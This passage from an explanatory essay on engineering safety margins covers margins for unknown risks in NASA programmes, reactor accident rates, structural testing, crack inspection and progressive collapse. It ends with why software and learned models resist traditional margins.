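P(total) ≈ P(modelled) + P(omitted)

The sum counts cases where both happen twice, but these are negligible when the probabilities are small. Take the hanging rod with a normally distributed load, and suppose the omitted part is 1 in 1,000 and extra strength has no effect on it. Among 100,000 such rods, the expected failures are:

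| Safety factor | Modelled | Omitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 921 | 100 | 1,021 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 cuts the total failure rate about tenfold, from about 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, while the modelled part falls almost three-hundredfold. Raising it from 2 to 3 prevents only 3 more failures in 100,000. If the load follows the Gumbel distribution instead, the modelled part is still 47 in 100,000 at a factor of 2, so raising the factor to 3 reduces the total from 147 to 100. Unmodelled failures keep the total from falling below 100 under either distribution, but it takes a larger factor to get close to that limit with the Gumbel distribution.

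The floor is lower if some of the omitted causes meet the three conditions. If half of them are overloads that a factor of 3 would absorb, the total at that factor is 50 instead of 100. Extra strength can also raise the floor. If the added weight and stiffness increase the omitted part by a fifth between factors of 2 and 3, the total rises from 103 to 120, even though the calculated probability of failure falls more than twenty-thousandfold.

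The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the calculation for a real structure does not include the omitted risk. But that risk still affects what designers should spend money on. At a factor of 2, extra strength that reduces only the modelled risk can prevent at most 3 of the 103 failures, while a full-scale test that led designers to remove half of the omitted risk would prevent 50.

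## Can past failures show how much risk an analysis has missed?

Engineers can't calculate the risk of failures they have left out of an analysis, but they can look at how much earlier analyses underestimated risk. If the real risk of flying earlier spacecraft was five times the calculated risk, the designers of a new one might assume that its real risk is also five times what they calculate. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett propose routinely making this allowance in safety decisions for complex systems.

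Unknown risks are those nobody has identified, while underappreciated risks are those that analysts have identified but rate too low because they do not understand the causes well enough. Both Space Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Before the Challenger accident, engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold. Before Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, they knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter.

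### A margin on the calculated probability

To calculate the risk of a new vehicle, NASA's analysts list the accident scenarios they can think of, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities. NASA compares the total with a safety threshold, the highest probability of losing the crew that it will accept on the first flights. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes a margin for missed risks, which analysts would subtract from the threshold before making this comparison. The calculated risk could then be no higher than the remainder.

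Benjamin and colleagues express the allowance as a multiple of the calculated risk. If m is that multiple,

expected real risk = calculated risk × (1 + m)

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100 and m is 4. The calculated risk then can't exceed 1 in 500. A vehicle with a calculated risk of 1 in 300 would easily meet the threshold without the margin, but with the margin its expected risk is 1 in 60, which is too high. The margin shrinks as the vehicle flies and engineers remove causes of failure.

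### The Shuttle in hindsight

After the Columbia accident, NASA's analysts built a risk model for the Shuttle. In 2011, T. Hamlin and colleagues used it to estimate, in hindsight, the risk to the crew on every flight. They put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12.

One of the three people who proposed the margin then estimated the risk that a thorough analyst could have calculated before the accidents. He replaced the model's probabilities for debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic booster failure with the values that analysts assigned at the end of the programme. The real risk came out at about five times the resulting estimate before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, and about three times the estimate before the 87th.

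Nobody made the edited estimate at the time; it was reconstructed later. A 1982 study by the J. H. Wiggins Company put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and R. K. Weatherwax estimated about 1 in 35 a year later. If the real risk was 1 in 12, the Wiggins figures were too low by a factor of at least 80 and Weatherwax's by a factor of about 3. The ratio evidently depends on the quality of the analysis, and Benjamin and colleagues say their margins apply only to full-scope assessments.

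The flight record alone could not have produced the factor of 5. The chance that the first loss comes on exactly the 25th flight is 1.0 percent if the risk is 1 in 12 on every flight, and 1.1 percent if it is 1 in 60. The factor therefore depends on the hindsight model and the choice of replacement values.

### New rockets and nuclear reactors

Benjamin and colleagues also compare the early and later records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of these had launched at least five times by 1999, and 21 of the 75 launches in their first five attempts failed, or 28 percent. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches was about 7 percent.

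This fourfold difference measures how much the rockets improved. It doesn't directly measure how far forecasts fell short, because nobody had made a probabilistic risk assessment for most of the rockets. Some of the improvement also came from reducing known risks. The authors estimate that known risks fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 2 as the Soyuz and Molniya family, Atlas and Delta matured. If that was typical, missed risks explain only a further factor of about 2. The authors make a similar correction to records of other equipment, which lowers the ratio of early to mature failure rates from as much as 12 to about 6 for hydro-mechanical devices, and from as much as 6 to about 3 for US Army systems.

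Total risk fell at a similar pace for Soyuz and Molniya, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle while missed risks dominated. The fitted curve is

risk on flight n = initial risk × e^(−0.018n)

which halves after about 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to a policy of removing each cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

Nuclear reactors allow a more direct comparison because there was a published forecast. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate in that early period was about ten times the prediction.

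Benjamin and colleagues think only Fukushima came from a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators made mistakes that existing analyses did not cover.

### The recommended margins

Benjamin and colleagues turn this evidence into guidelines for systems that have not yet operated, with a margin of zero for mature ones:

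| Margin, as a multiple of known risk | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | The four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety before cost and schedule, inclusive management, no major new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety; or strong time pressure and new technology, with safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle if it had had its later improvements from the start |
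| About 4 | Strong time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, hierarchical management, new technology | The Shuttle; reactors |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond experience | Soyuz and Molniya |

They consider 4 typical for a complex system with little or no operating experience. The numbers are partly based on judgement. For example, they found almost no missed risk in Delta's early flights, which would imply a margin of 0, but they recommend about 1.

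Using a multiple also assumes that missed risks shrink along with known ones. Benjamin and colleagues argue that this often happens because many safety measures protect against several dangers. After Columbia, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle's surface in orbit for damage from foam. The inspections also helped detect damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails when designers reduce a known risk with a measure that protects only against that risk.

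When the designers of the hanging rod used more steel to raise its safety factor from 1.5 to 2, the modelled failures fell from 921 to 3 in 100,000, while the omitted failures stayed at 100. The right allowance for omitted failures was therefore about 0.1 times the modelled failures at first and about 33 times afterwards. A fixed multiple of 4 would have cut the allowance from 3,684 to 12, even though the omitted risk had not changed.

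### Do buildings and bridges fail more often than calculated?

Unlike the Shuttle, most types of ordinary structure fail less often than calculated. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compares median calculated failure probabilities with observed collapse rates for eight types of structure, and the calculated figure is higher for seven of them. The exception is nuclear plants, whose calculated figure is only 12 percent too low. Bridges have a calculated probability of about 2.0 in 10,000 and an observed rate of 1.2 in 10,000. Across all types, the calculated figure is typically about twice the observed one.

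Proske attributes the difference to quality control and cautious assumptions. The difference would also make sense if missed risks shrink with experience, since engineers have built bridges for thousands of years and changed the rules after collapses. Proske cites an estimate that lack of knowledge caused more than half of bridge collapses before 1900 and causes almost none today.

The comparison has serious weaknesses, however. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, found that calculated failure probabilities for buildings ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion per year. Without earthquakes and floods, the median calculated probability was about three times the observed collapse rate. With them, the ratio could range from just below 1 to well over 20. A calculated failure also means only that one part exceeds one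 limit, which may not make the building collapse.

Even a perfect match between the averages would not show that the calculations included the right causes. Floods and river erosion cause most bridge collapses. If engineers overestimate the risk from heavy traffic and leave out the risk from rivers, the two errors can cancel out in the total. Proske and Schmid have not yet compared collapses with calculations for the same cause.

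Human error is an obvious risk for an analysis to miss, since building standards generally exclude it. Brehm and Hertle (2021), in *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors*, report that human error accounts for by far the larger share of structural failures and that safety factors do not cover it. But Proske thinks poor design and poor quality control play a minor role in developed countries today.

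Estimates of the share of failures caused by human error may differ because investigators classify causes differently. If a flood undermines a bridge, one investigator may blame the flood and another the designer who made the foundations too shallow. An article in STRUCTURE magazine (2015) argues that materials always obey physical laws, so every failure is ultimately due to people falling short. By that definition the share is 100 percent, which doesn't show how large a margin should be. Estimates of the probability of failure also vary, with three studies of human error in Proske and Schmid's collection giving annual figures from about 6 in a million to 9 in 100.

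### When the calculated risk is one in a billion

A margin of 4 is a large correction to a calculated risk of 1 in 500, but it may be far too small for a calculated risk of 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

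P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

This has the same two-part form as the sum of modelled and omitted risks. Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The possible flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If the report had calculated a risk of 1 in 10 instead, the possible flaw would barely change the total.

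Ord and colleagues argue that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable figure for the chance that an analysis is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny of top journals. Their examples from physics include the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Another is a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, which had about 30 steps and put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one.

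Ord and colleagues argue that an error is more likely to make a reported risk too low than too high when that risk is close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. A bigger difficulty is that they have no data on the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk in the example is only 2 in a billion. Most flawed safety arguments probably concern things that are safe anyway, so the chance of catastrophe depends on how plausible the danger was before anyone wrote the report.

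The possibility of a flawed analysis matters more when the calculated risk is smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With the two chances of 1 in 1,000 from the example above, the total risk would still be 1 in a million, so lowering the calculated figure would achieve nothing. Independent arguments would help more. If two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

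### Which earlier systems count as similar?

Designers who want to use a margin from past experience must choose which systems to compare with theirs. Benjamin and colleagues put total early risk at about 10 times known risk for Soyuz and Molniya, 3 times for Atlas and about equal to it for Delta. Even Delta's figure depends on whether its history includes Thor, the earlier rocket that its designers started from, replacing the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor failed in 5 of 10 launches in its first year, whereas Delta failed in 1 of its first 5, so treating them as one programme would give a much higher early failure rate.

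It is sensible to match systems by time pressure, management and technology, as the recommended margins do, but four launch programmes are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. It is also easier to call an organisation's management poor after an accident.

Reactors raise the same problem. The Reactor Safety Study's forecast covered American plants, but two of the three core melts happened elsewhere. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some nuclear experts think each reactor is so unusual that nobody can assign it a risk.

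Benjamin and colleagues would probably reply that a designer has to choose a margin, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that missed risks are small. This is a strong argument for some margin on a new system, but it does not establish whether the margin should be 2, 4 or 9. They also describe their numbers as guidelines and invite other estimates.

### How much can a few accidents show?

If the forecast of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years had been right, the expected number of core melts by the end of 2012 would have been 0.75. Assuming accidents are independent and equally likely in every reactor-year, the probability of three or more would have been about 4 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of real to predicted risk runs from about 0.8 to 12.

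The number of core-damage events is also uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single event started it, although it damaged several cores. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives 3 to 5 events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, which implies a ratio between 4 and 10.

One remedy is to include less serious events. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* uses a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies that rely only on the official international severity scale. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, recommend investigating every anomaly, not just obvious near misses, because many failure mechanisms first appear in a mild form. O-ring damage and foam impacts, for example, had both occurred on earlier Shuttle flights.

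Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, estimates missed errors from the disagreement between independent measurements of the same quantity, rather than from accidents. In his three case studies, allowing for these errors roughly doubled the central uncertainty but raised the probabilities of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. The two methods he tried usually gave probabilities for such values that differed by a factor of about ten, and he warns that both methods are themselves models. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly.

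### Surviving long enough to learn

The fall in launch risk depended on engineers surviving each failure, finding its cause and fixing it before too many more launches. If a system's first failure would be catastrophic, a margin that shrinks over 40 flights is of little use.

Past survival can also make a risk look smaller than it is. The Brookhaven safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or other observed bodies. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord and colleagues report that the collider had run for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected this flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom's new estimate still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

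Learning does not always reduce risk. Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that changes can introduce new ways of failing and that missed risks may never become insignificant. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris hit the orbiter, and total risk rises by about 80 percent in the hindsight model. They also think that curves of past improvement only weakly predict the risk of a first flight. Since Dezfuli helped write the margin proposal, its authors would probably accept much of this and reply that the margin should rise again after a major change.

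### Can anyone measure an undiscovered risk?

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, object that some of these risks have no measurable probability. They represent what engineers know at a given time as a set of events, which grows as engineers make discoveries. The time when an undiscovered failure mechanism will appear depends on information outside that set. Wortman and Kee conclude that, given only today's information, the probability of protection failing at that time is undefined.

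Wortman and Kee's formal conclusion seems too strong. Probability theory can assign a probability to an event when present information does not determine whether it occurs, and they themselves assume that the time of discovery has a probability distribution. Their practical point is better, because engineers cannot calculate that distribution for a mechanism they have not imagined.

Benjamin and colleagues would probably answer that they are estimating how often new rockets fail from causes that nobody foresaw, which doesn't require identifying those causes. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones or why. The rocket estimate works only if the next rocket resembles the earlier ones, and analysts have far fewer rockets to learn from than insurers have houses.

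Wortman and Kee prefer to rely on physical safety margins and several layers of protection. In December 1995, a reactor at the South Texas Project shut down unexpectedly, and 3 of its 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of full insertion. The fuel assemblies around them had begun to buckle after long exposure to radiation, which nobody had expected in that type of reactor. The rods still had enough spare capacity to keep the reactor shut down.

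## What do engineers add when they expect their models to be incomplete?

Besides adding strength, engineers load whole structures to see what breaks, inspect aircraft for cracks they assume are already there, and design buildings to survive the loss of a column, whatever the cause. These measures require less knowledge of what will go wrong, but each depends on its own assumptions.

### Testing the whole structure

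A full-scale test can reveal a failure mechanism that nobody listed, because the structure fails by whichever mechanism takes the least load, whether or not the model includes it. The upright rod, for example, would have buckled in a test at its full length.

A strength test's result holds only for the conditions the engineers apply. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) describes the usual strength test as a set of steady loads along three perpendicular axes, covering the critical load conditions. Engineers choose those conditions, so the test depends partly on the same understanding as the model. Steady loads would not have produced the twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows deck, and a single overload does not reveal fatigue. The test article must also match the structure in service, unlike the Comet's test cabin, which had been overpressured.

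The load applied in the test also matters. In NASA's prototype approach, engineers build a separate copy of the structure and test it to the ultimate load, which for metal is 1.4 times the limit load. In the protoflight approach, they test the article that will fly, but only to 1.2 times the limit load, and they design it not to yield below 1.25 times the limit load. Suppose the limit load is 100 kilonewtons and an overlooked mechanism would break the structure at 130. The prototype would break before the load reached 140, and the engineers would discover the mechanism, but the protoflight structure would pass because its test stops at 120.

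The protoflight test saves the cost of a second structure and checks the workmanship of the one that will fly. A prototype test cannot detect poor workmanship in a later copy, so NASA also requires workmanship checks on the flight hardware.

### How a factor of 2.0 came to replace testing

Testing every load-carrying part of a spacecraft is often impractical. Zipay and colleagues tried to find out how a safety factor of 2.0 came to be accepted in place of testing. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, some US Air Force payloads had already passed tests to ultimate load but needed modifications before they could fly on the Shuttle. Engineers agreed to certify the modifications by analysis alone if the calculated safety factor was 2.0.

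For the Air Force payloads, a factor of 2.0 covered changes to structures that tests had already proved. The rules for the International Space Station later permitted the same factor for untested structures designed mainly for loads in orbit, while the rules for Shuttle payloads gave no factor for untested structures. Designers in both groups came to use 2.0 for structures with no history of testing, and many eventually treated it as a general rule. Skylab's untested launch shroud had a factor of 3.0, and NASA's Goddard centre recommends 2.6, so the choice of 2.0 does not seem to come from a common calculation.

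Zipay and colleagues call this practice unacceptable because they think even a high factor does not make up for faulty analysis or workmanship. The upright rod, with a calculated factor of 3.9, would have satisfied the informal rule and still buckled.

NASA's standard is similar but less strict. Projects that skip strength tests on metal structures generally need both larger factors and a separate justification, for example that the structure is simple, with obvious load paths and well-known loads, or that it closely resembles one that has passed a test. The standard lets a larger factor replace a proof test in one case, which is unpressurised glass on robotic missions, such as a lens, whose failure would not endanger anyone. That glass can skip the test if its factor is 5 instead of 3.

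### Assuming that a crack already exists

Aircraft engineers use an approach called damage tolerance, which US rules have required for new airliner designs since 1978. They assume that a crack exists in a critical place, calculate how fast it will grow, and schedule inspections so that inspectors should find it before it becomes dangerous. They do not need to know whether the crack came from a manufacturing flaw, a scratch or fatigue.

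A common equation for crack growth is

growth per flight = C (σ√(πa))³

where a is half the length of the crack in metres, σ is the rise in stress on each flight in megapascals, and C depends on the metal. Adding up the growth over many flights gives the number of flights in which the crack grows from a₁ to a₂:

flights = 2 / (C(σ√π)³) × (1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂)

Plausible values for an aluminium cabin skin are 100 megapascals for σ and 10⁻¹⁰ for C. If inspectors can find the crack once a reaches 10 millimetres, and the skin tears open at 100 millimetres, a crack that starts at 1 millimetre takes about 78,000 flights to become detectable but only about 25,000 more to become critical.

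An inspection every 12,000 flights gives inspectors at least two chances to find the crack. If they miss such a crack 10 percent of the time and the misses are independent, they will miss it both times in 1 case out of 100. An inspection every 8,000 flights gives them three chances and reduces the chance of missing it every time to 1 in 1,000.

These numbers depend on the calculated stress. If the real stress is 20 percent higher, the crack needs only about 14,000 flights to grow from 10 to 100 millimetres, and inspecting every 12,000 flights guarantees only one inspection in that time. The numbers also depend on how reliably inspectors find and measure cracks. Vrouwenvelder points out that for some inspection techniques nobody has measured the probability of detecting a crack, and that a crack measured at 3 millimetres may really be 2 or 4. Misses also may not be independent. On China Airlines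 Flight 611, a repair sheet hid the cracks beneath it from every inspection of the outside.

The damage may also differ from the kind engineers assumed in their calculation. In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof in flight after many small cracks at neighbouring rivet holes joined up. An inspection interval based on one crack growing through sound metal is too long when many cracks can join in this way.

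### The collapse at Ronan Point

Building codes have rules that cover damage from any cause largely because of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London. It was made of precast concrete panels and had no frame, so each floor rested only on the walls directly below. On 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor lit her stove and ignited leaking gas.

According to a case study from UNC Charlotte, the explosion pushed out the walls at the corner of the flat. The floors above had no other support and fell. Their impact broke the floor below, and the corner of the building collapsed storey by storey to the ground. Four people died according to the case study, or five according to London Museum's *Built to fail*.

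The explosion was small. The tenant's hearing survived, which suggests a pressure below 70 kilopascals, and investigators estimated that about 21 kilopascals was enough to move the outer wall. The official inquiry found that a fire or a strong wind could have started a similar collapse. The designers had allowed for a wind of 100 kilometres per hour, but a wind of 170 kilometres per hour, with nearly three times the force, was likely about once in 60 years at a height of 200 feet.

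The building nevertheless met the regulations. Building's *What went wrong and why* reports the inquiry's finding that most structural engineers working on such blocks had not considered progressive collapse, in which one local failure sets off others. The authorities rebuilt the corner and banned gas from the building, which removed one possible trigger, but wind or fire could still cause such a collapse. When workers took the building apart in 1986, they found that some crucial joints between floors and walls contained less than half the specified mortar.

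### Rules for damage from any cause

In 1970, England began requiring designers of buildings over four storeys to show that a building would stay standing, with a reduced safety factor, after it lost a wall or another defined part. The European standards body CEN later took a similar approach in *Eurocode 1* (2006), which requires designers to limit the failure that could follow from an "unspecified cause" and offers several ways to do it.

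One option is to provide alternative load paths. On paper, the designer removes each supporting column or wall in turn and checks whether the rest of the structure can carry the load. Some local collapse is acceptable, up to a suggested limit of 100 square metres or 15 percent of the floor area, whichever is less, on each of two adjacent floors. For a building with floors of 500 square metres, that is 75 square metres per floor.

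If a building can't safely lose a particular column or wall, the designer can treat it as a key element and strengthen it. CEN recommends that a key element should withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre from any direction. On a wall panel 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high, that is 340 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 35 tonnes. This pressure is about 1.6 times the one that moved the outer wall at Ronan Point, but an explosion could exceed it.

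Designers can also follow fixed rules for tying the building together, usually with continuous steel through the floors and columns. These rules do not require them to analyse any particular kind of damage.

CEN is moving the strategies for robustness to EN 1990, the Eurocode on the basis of design, according to BSI's *Eurocode 1* (2025), the British edition of the replacement standard. The new part on accidental loads covers identifiable causes, plus forces for ties and key elements. In the UK, the 2006 text normally still applies until 30 March 2028.

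### When connections spread the damage

Ties help only if the structure around the damage can resist their pull. Suppose a building loses a column that supported 300 kilonewtons from one floor, and the floor beams on either side sag and hang like a cable between the neighbouring columns. The tension in them is approximately

T = PL / 2d

where P is the load the column carried, L is the distance to each neighbouring column and d is the sag. If the columns are 6 metres apart and the beams sag by 0.6 metres, the tension is 1,500 kilonewtons, five times the load on the lost column. If the neighbouring columns and floors can resist this sideways pull, the floor hangs in place. Otherwise the ties drag them inwards.

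Two timber roof collapses show how the connections between main supports can affect how far a failure spreads. In January 2003, two of the twelve main trusses of a new arena in Ballerup, Denmark, collapsed because of a design error. The other ten had the same error, but the light beams between the trusses were too weakly attached to pull them down. In January 2006, a roof girder at an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Germany, failed under snow after moisture had weakened its glued joints. Strong crossbeams passed its load to the neighbouring girders, which had the same weakness, and the whole roof fell, killing 15 people.

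Alternative load paths assume that the neighbouring parts are sound. This is reasonable for a gas explosion or a lorry hitting a column, both of which usually cause local damage, but less so for a mechanism missing from the design calculations, because the same omission may have weakened every similar part. André, Anghileri and colleagues, in *Support to the implementation, harmonization and further development of the Eurocodes*, emphasise that designers should allow for ageing and deterioration, which can also weaken many parts at once.

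*Updating Eurocode 5*, by Palma, Andersen and Dietsch, describes draft guidance for timber structures that includes two strategies. Designers can make the structure strong enough to survive the loss of a member, or they can divide it into segments joined by "fuse" elements, which break so that one segment can fall without the others. Segmentation sacrifices part of the building and endangers anyone inside that part. It also requires the designer to know which connections will break first.

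### Comparison with a larger safety factor

Vrouwenvelder considers completely unknown hazards very rare in structural engineering. He says that hazards engineers forgot, neglected or underestimated matter more, and that engineers developed the idea of robustness to deal with them. With all these measures, engineers assume less about the cause of a failure than they would in a calculation, but they have to make assumptions about the damage or the test instead.

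| Measure | What engineers need not know | What they must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Larger safety factor | Where the extra load or weakness comes from | It acts through parts that the added strength reinforces, and it is smaller than the reserve |
| Full-scale test | Which mechanism will cause failure | The test conditions match service, and later copies match the test article |
| Damage tolerance | Why a crack started | Where it is, how fast it grows and how reliably inspectors find it |
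| Ties and alternative load paths | Why a member failed | Only a limited part fails, and its neighbours can take the load |
| Strengthened key element | What causes the pressure | The pressure stays below the design value |
| Segmentation | Why a segment fell | The connections break before they pull down the next segment |

In the earlier example of hanging rods, 103 of 100,000 rods failed at a safety factor of 2, 100 of them from omitted causes. Raising the factor to 3 prevented only the other 3 failures. Suppose instead that each rod is one of several holding up a roof, and that the roof survives the loss of one rod nine times out of ten. The 103 failures would then cause only about 10 collapses.

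This reduction depends on the rods failing separately. If half of the omitted failures come from a fault that all the rods in a roof share, such as corrosion at the upper joint, and the neighbouring rods then give way too, the number of collapses rises to about 55. A sufficiently destructive action can also defeat any design, as JCSS's *Annex A* accepts.

Alternative load paths also need spare strength. If four rods share a roof's weight equally and one fails, each of the others must carry a third more. If the rod snaps suddenly, the jolt can briefly double that increase, raising the load on each remaining rod to about 1.67 times its normal value. Undamaged rods with a safety factor of 1.5 would then break one after another, while rods with a factor of 2 would hold.

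## Does software have anything like spare strength?

Engineers can work out whether three rods will hold a roof after a fourth snaps, because load and strength are both forces, and a rod that can hold 20 kilonewtons can also hold 15. In any field, a safety margin requires that harm depend on something measurable, such as a force or a dose, and that engineers know roughly the value at which harm begins. Harm also must not jump or reverse as that quantity changes, or moving further from the dangerous value might not make anyone safer.

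The last condition can fail. Clausen and Cantwell point out that toxicologists who divide a dose by a safety factor assume that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause harm than a larger one. Toxicologists rely on this assumption because they may never have tested a dose as low as the resulting limit. Some dispute it because of hormesis, which Clausen and Cantwell describe as a harmful effect that is more common at a low dose than at a higher one.

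Nutrients are a simpler example. Adults need about 55 micrograms of selenium a day, and more than about 400 can harm them. Dividing 400 by a safety factor of 100 gives a limit of 4 micrograms, which would leave people deficient.

### The argument from continuity

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas joined a panel advising on the system's software and resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explains why he thought nobody could trust such software, and why programs in general are less reliable than other engineering products.

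Continuous functions describe most traditional products, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. If a beam bends by 4 millimetres under 10 kilonewtons and 8 under 20, an engineer can be fairly sure that it bends by about 6 under 15. Early digital machines were not continuous, but they had so few possible states that engineers could test every state. Computer chips have far too many states for that, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software is neither continuous nor repetitive, so Parnas thinks neither interpolating between test results nor testing exhaustively works for it.

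For example, many programs store whole numbers in 16 binary digits, which can represent values from −32,768 to 32,767. Adding 1 to 32,767 usually gives −32,768. A program that stores an aircraft's altitude in feet this way works up to 32,767 feet, but one foot higher it records the altitude as −32,768 feet. Test flights up to 30,000 feet would not reveal the error. Testing every case is rarely possible. A program with just two 32-digit binary inputs has about 18 billion billion input combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

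This makes it hard to overdesign software. A programmer who doubts a line of code can't add a margin the way an engineer who doubts a rod can double its thickness. Testing differs in a similar way, according to a report by the US National Academies. A few tests are strong evidence for a physical product, partly because its behaviour is continuous, but not for a program.

Parnas overstates how predictable continuous systems are when he writes that they contain "no hidden surprises". Continuous equations describe the wind on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the buckling of the upright rod, and both surprised their designers. His claim holds only while every component stays within its normal operating range, and designers can be wrong about where that range ends. Still, a designer can look for a few thresholds, such as the length at which a rod begins to buckle, whereas almost any line of a program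 can introduce a sudden jump in behaviour.

### Spare capacity, bad inputs and statistical testing

Programs have spare capacity in time and memory. A flight-control program that must finish a calculation every 20 milliseconds and normally takes 10 has a safety factor of 2 against running late. This factor meets the conditions for a margin fairly well, because time is measurable, the deadline is known, and more work usually takes more time.

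The margin can shrink quickly, however. In the simplest model of a queue, in which requests arrive at random,

average response time = working time / (1 − share of time the computer is busy)

If each request takes 10 milliseconds of work, the average response takes 20 milliseconds when the computer is busy half the time, 100 milliseconds when it is busy 90 percent of the time, and a second at 99 percent. Response time rises continuously, but an operator who has only seen the computer half busy could badly underestimate the effect of more traffic.

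Parnas accepts that spare capacity can help software survive failures, but only when other conditions also hold. He had seen such software succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, components failed rarely and independently, and missing a deadline did no lasting damage. He thought missile defence met none of these conditions. Spare capacity also doesn't correct wrong instructions. For example, a program that stores altitude in too few digits will still get the altitude wrong with twice the computing time.

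Programs can also tolerate bad inputs. A program might reject a reading of 4,000 degrees from a room thermometer and use the previous reading instead. This tolerance varies widely. *Reliability of Unix utilities* (Hayman, 1990) summarises an experiment in which researchers sent random characters to standard programs on the Unix operating system, and about 25 percent crashed or hung. The rest evidently had some tolerance, but it is hard to call it a margin, because no scale makes one string of random characters twice as severe as another, and a program that handles all of them may still fail on an ordinary input.

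Statistical testing does not require continuity. If testers draw inputs at random from those the program will meet in use, they can estimate how often it fails without knowing its internal structure. This gives them a failure rate instead of a distance from failure, which may be good enough when an occasional failure is acceptable. Standards differ on whether such evidence is enough for safety. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts these techniques, while DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, does not.

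NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot show software is reliable enough when lives depend on extremely low failure rates. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one computer.

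One way to reduce the testing is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 10,000 and fail independently, both fail on 1 in 100 million. But if a tenth of the inputs that make each version fail also make the other fail, both fail on 1 in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli find that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and they do not think it is safe to assume independence.

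### Safety reserves for learned models

In machine learning, a model is trained on examples, which adjusts the numbers inside it, instead of programmers writing the rules that connect inputs to outputs. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) proposed applying four engineering strategies to such models: designing hazards out, keeping safety reserves (Varshney's term for safety factors and margins together), failing safely, and using procedures such as audits.

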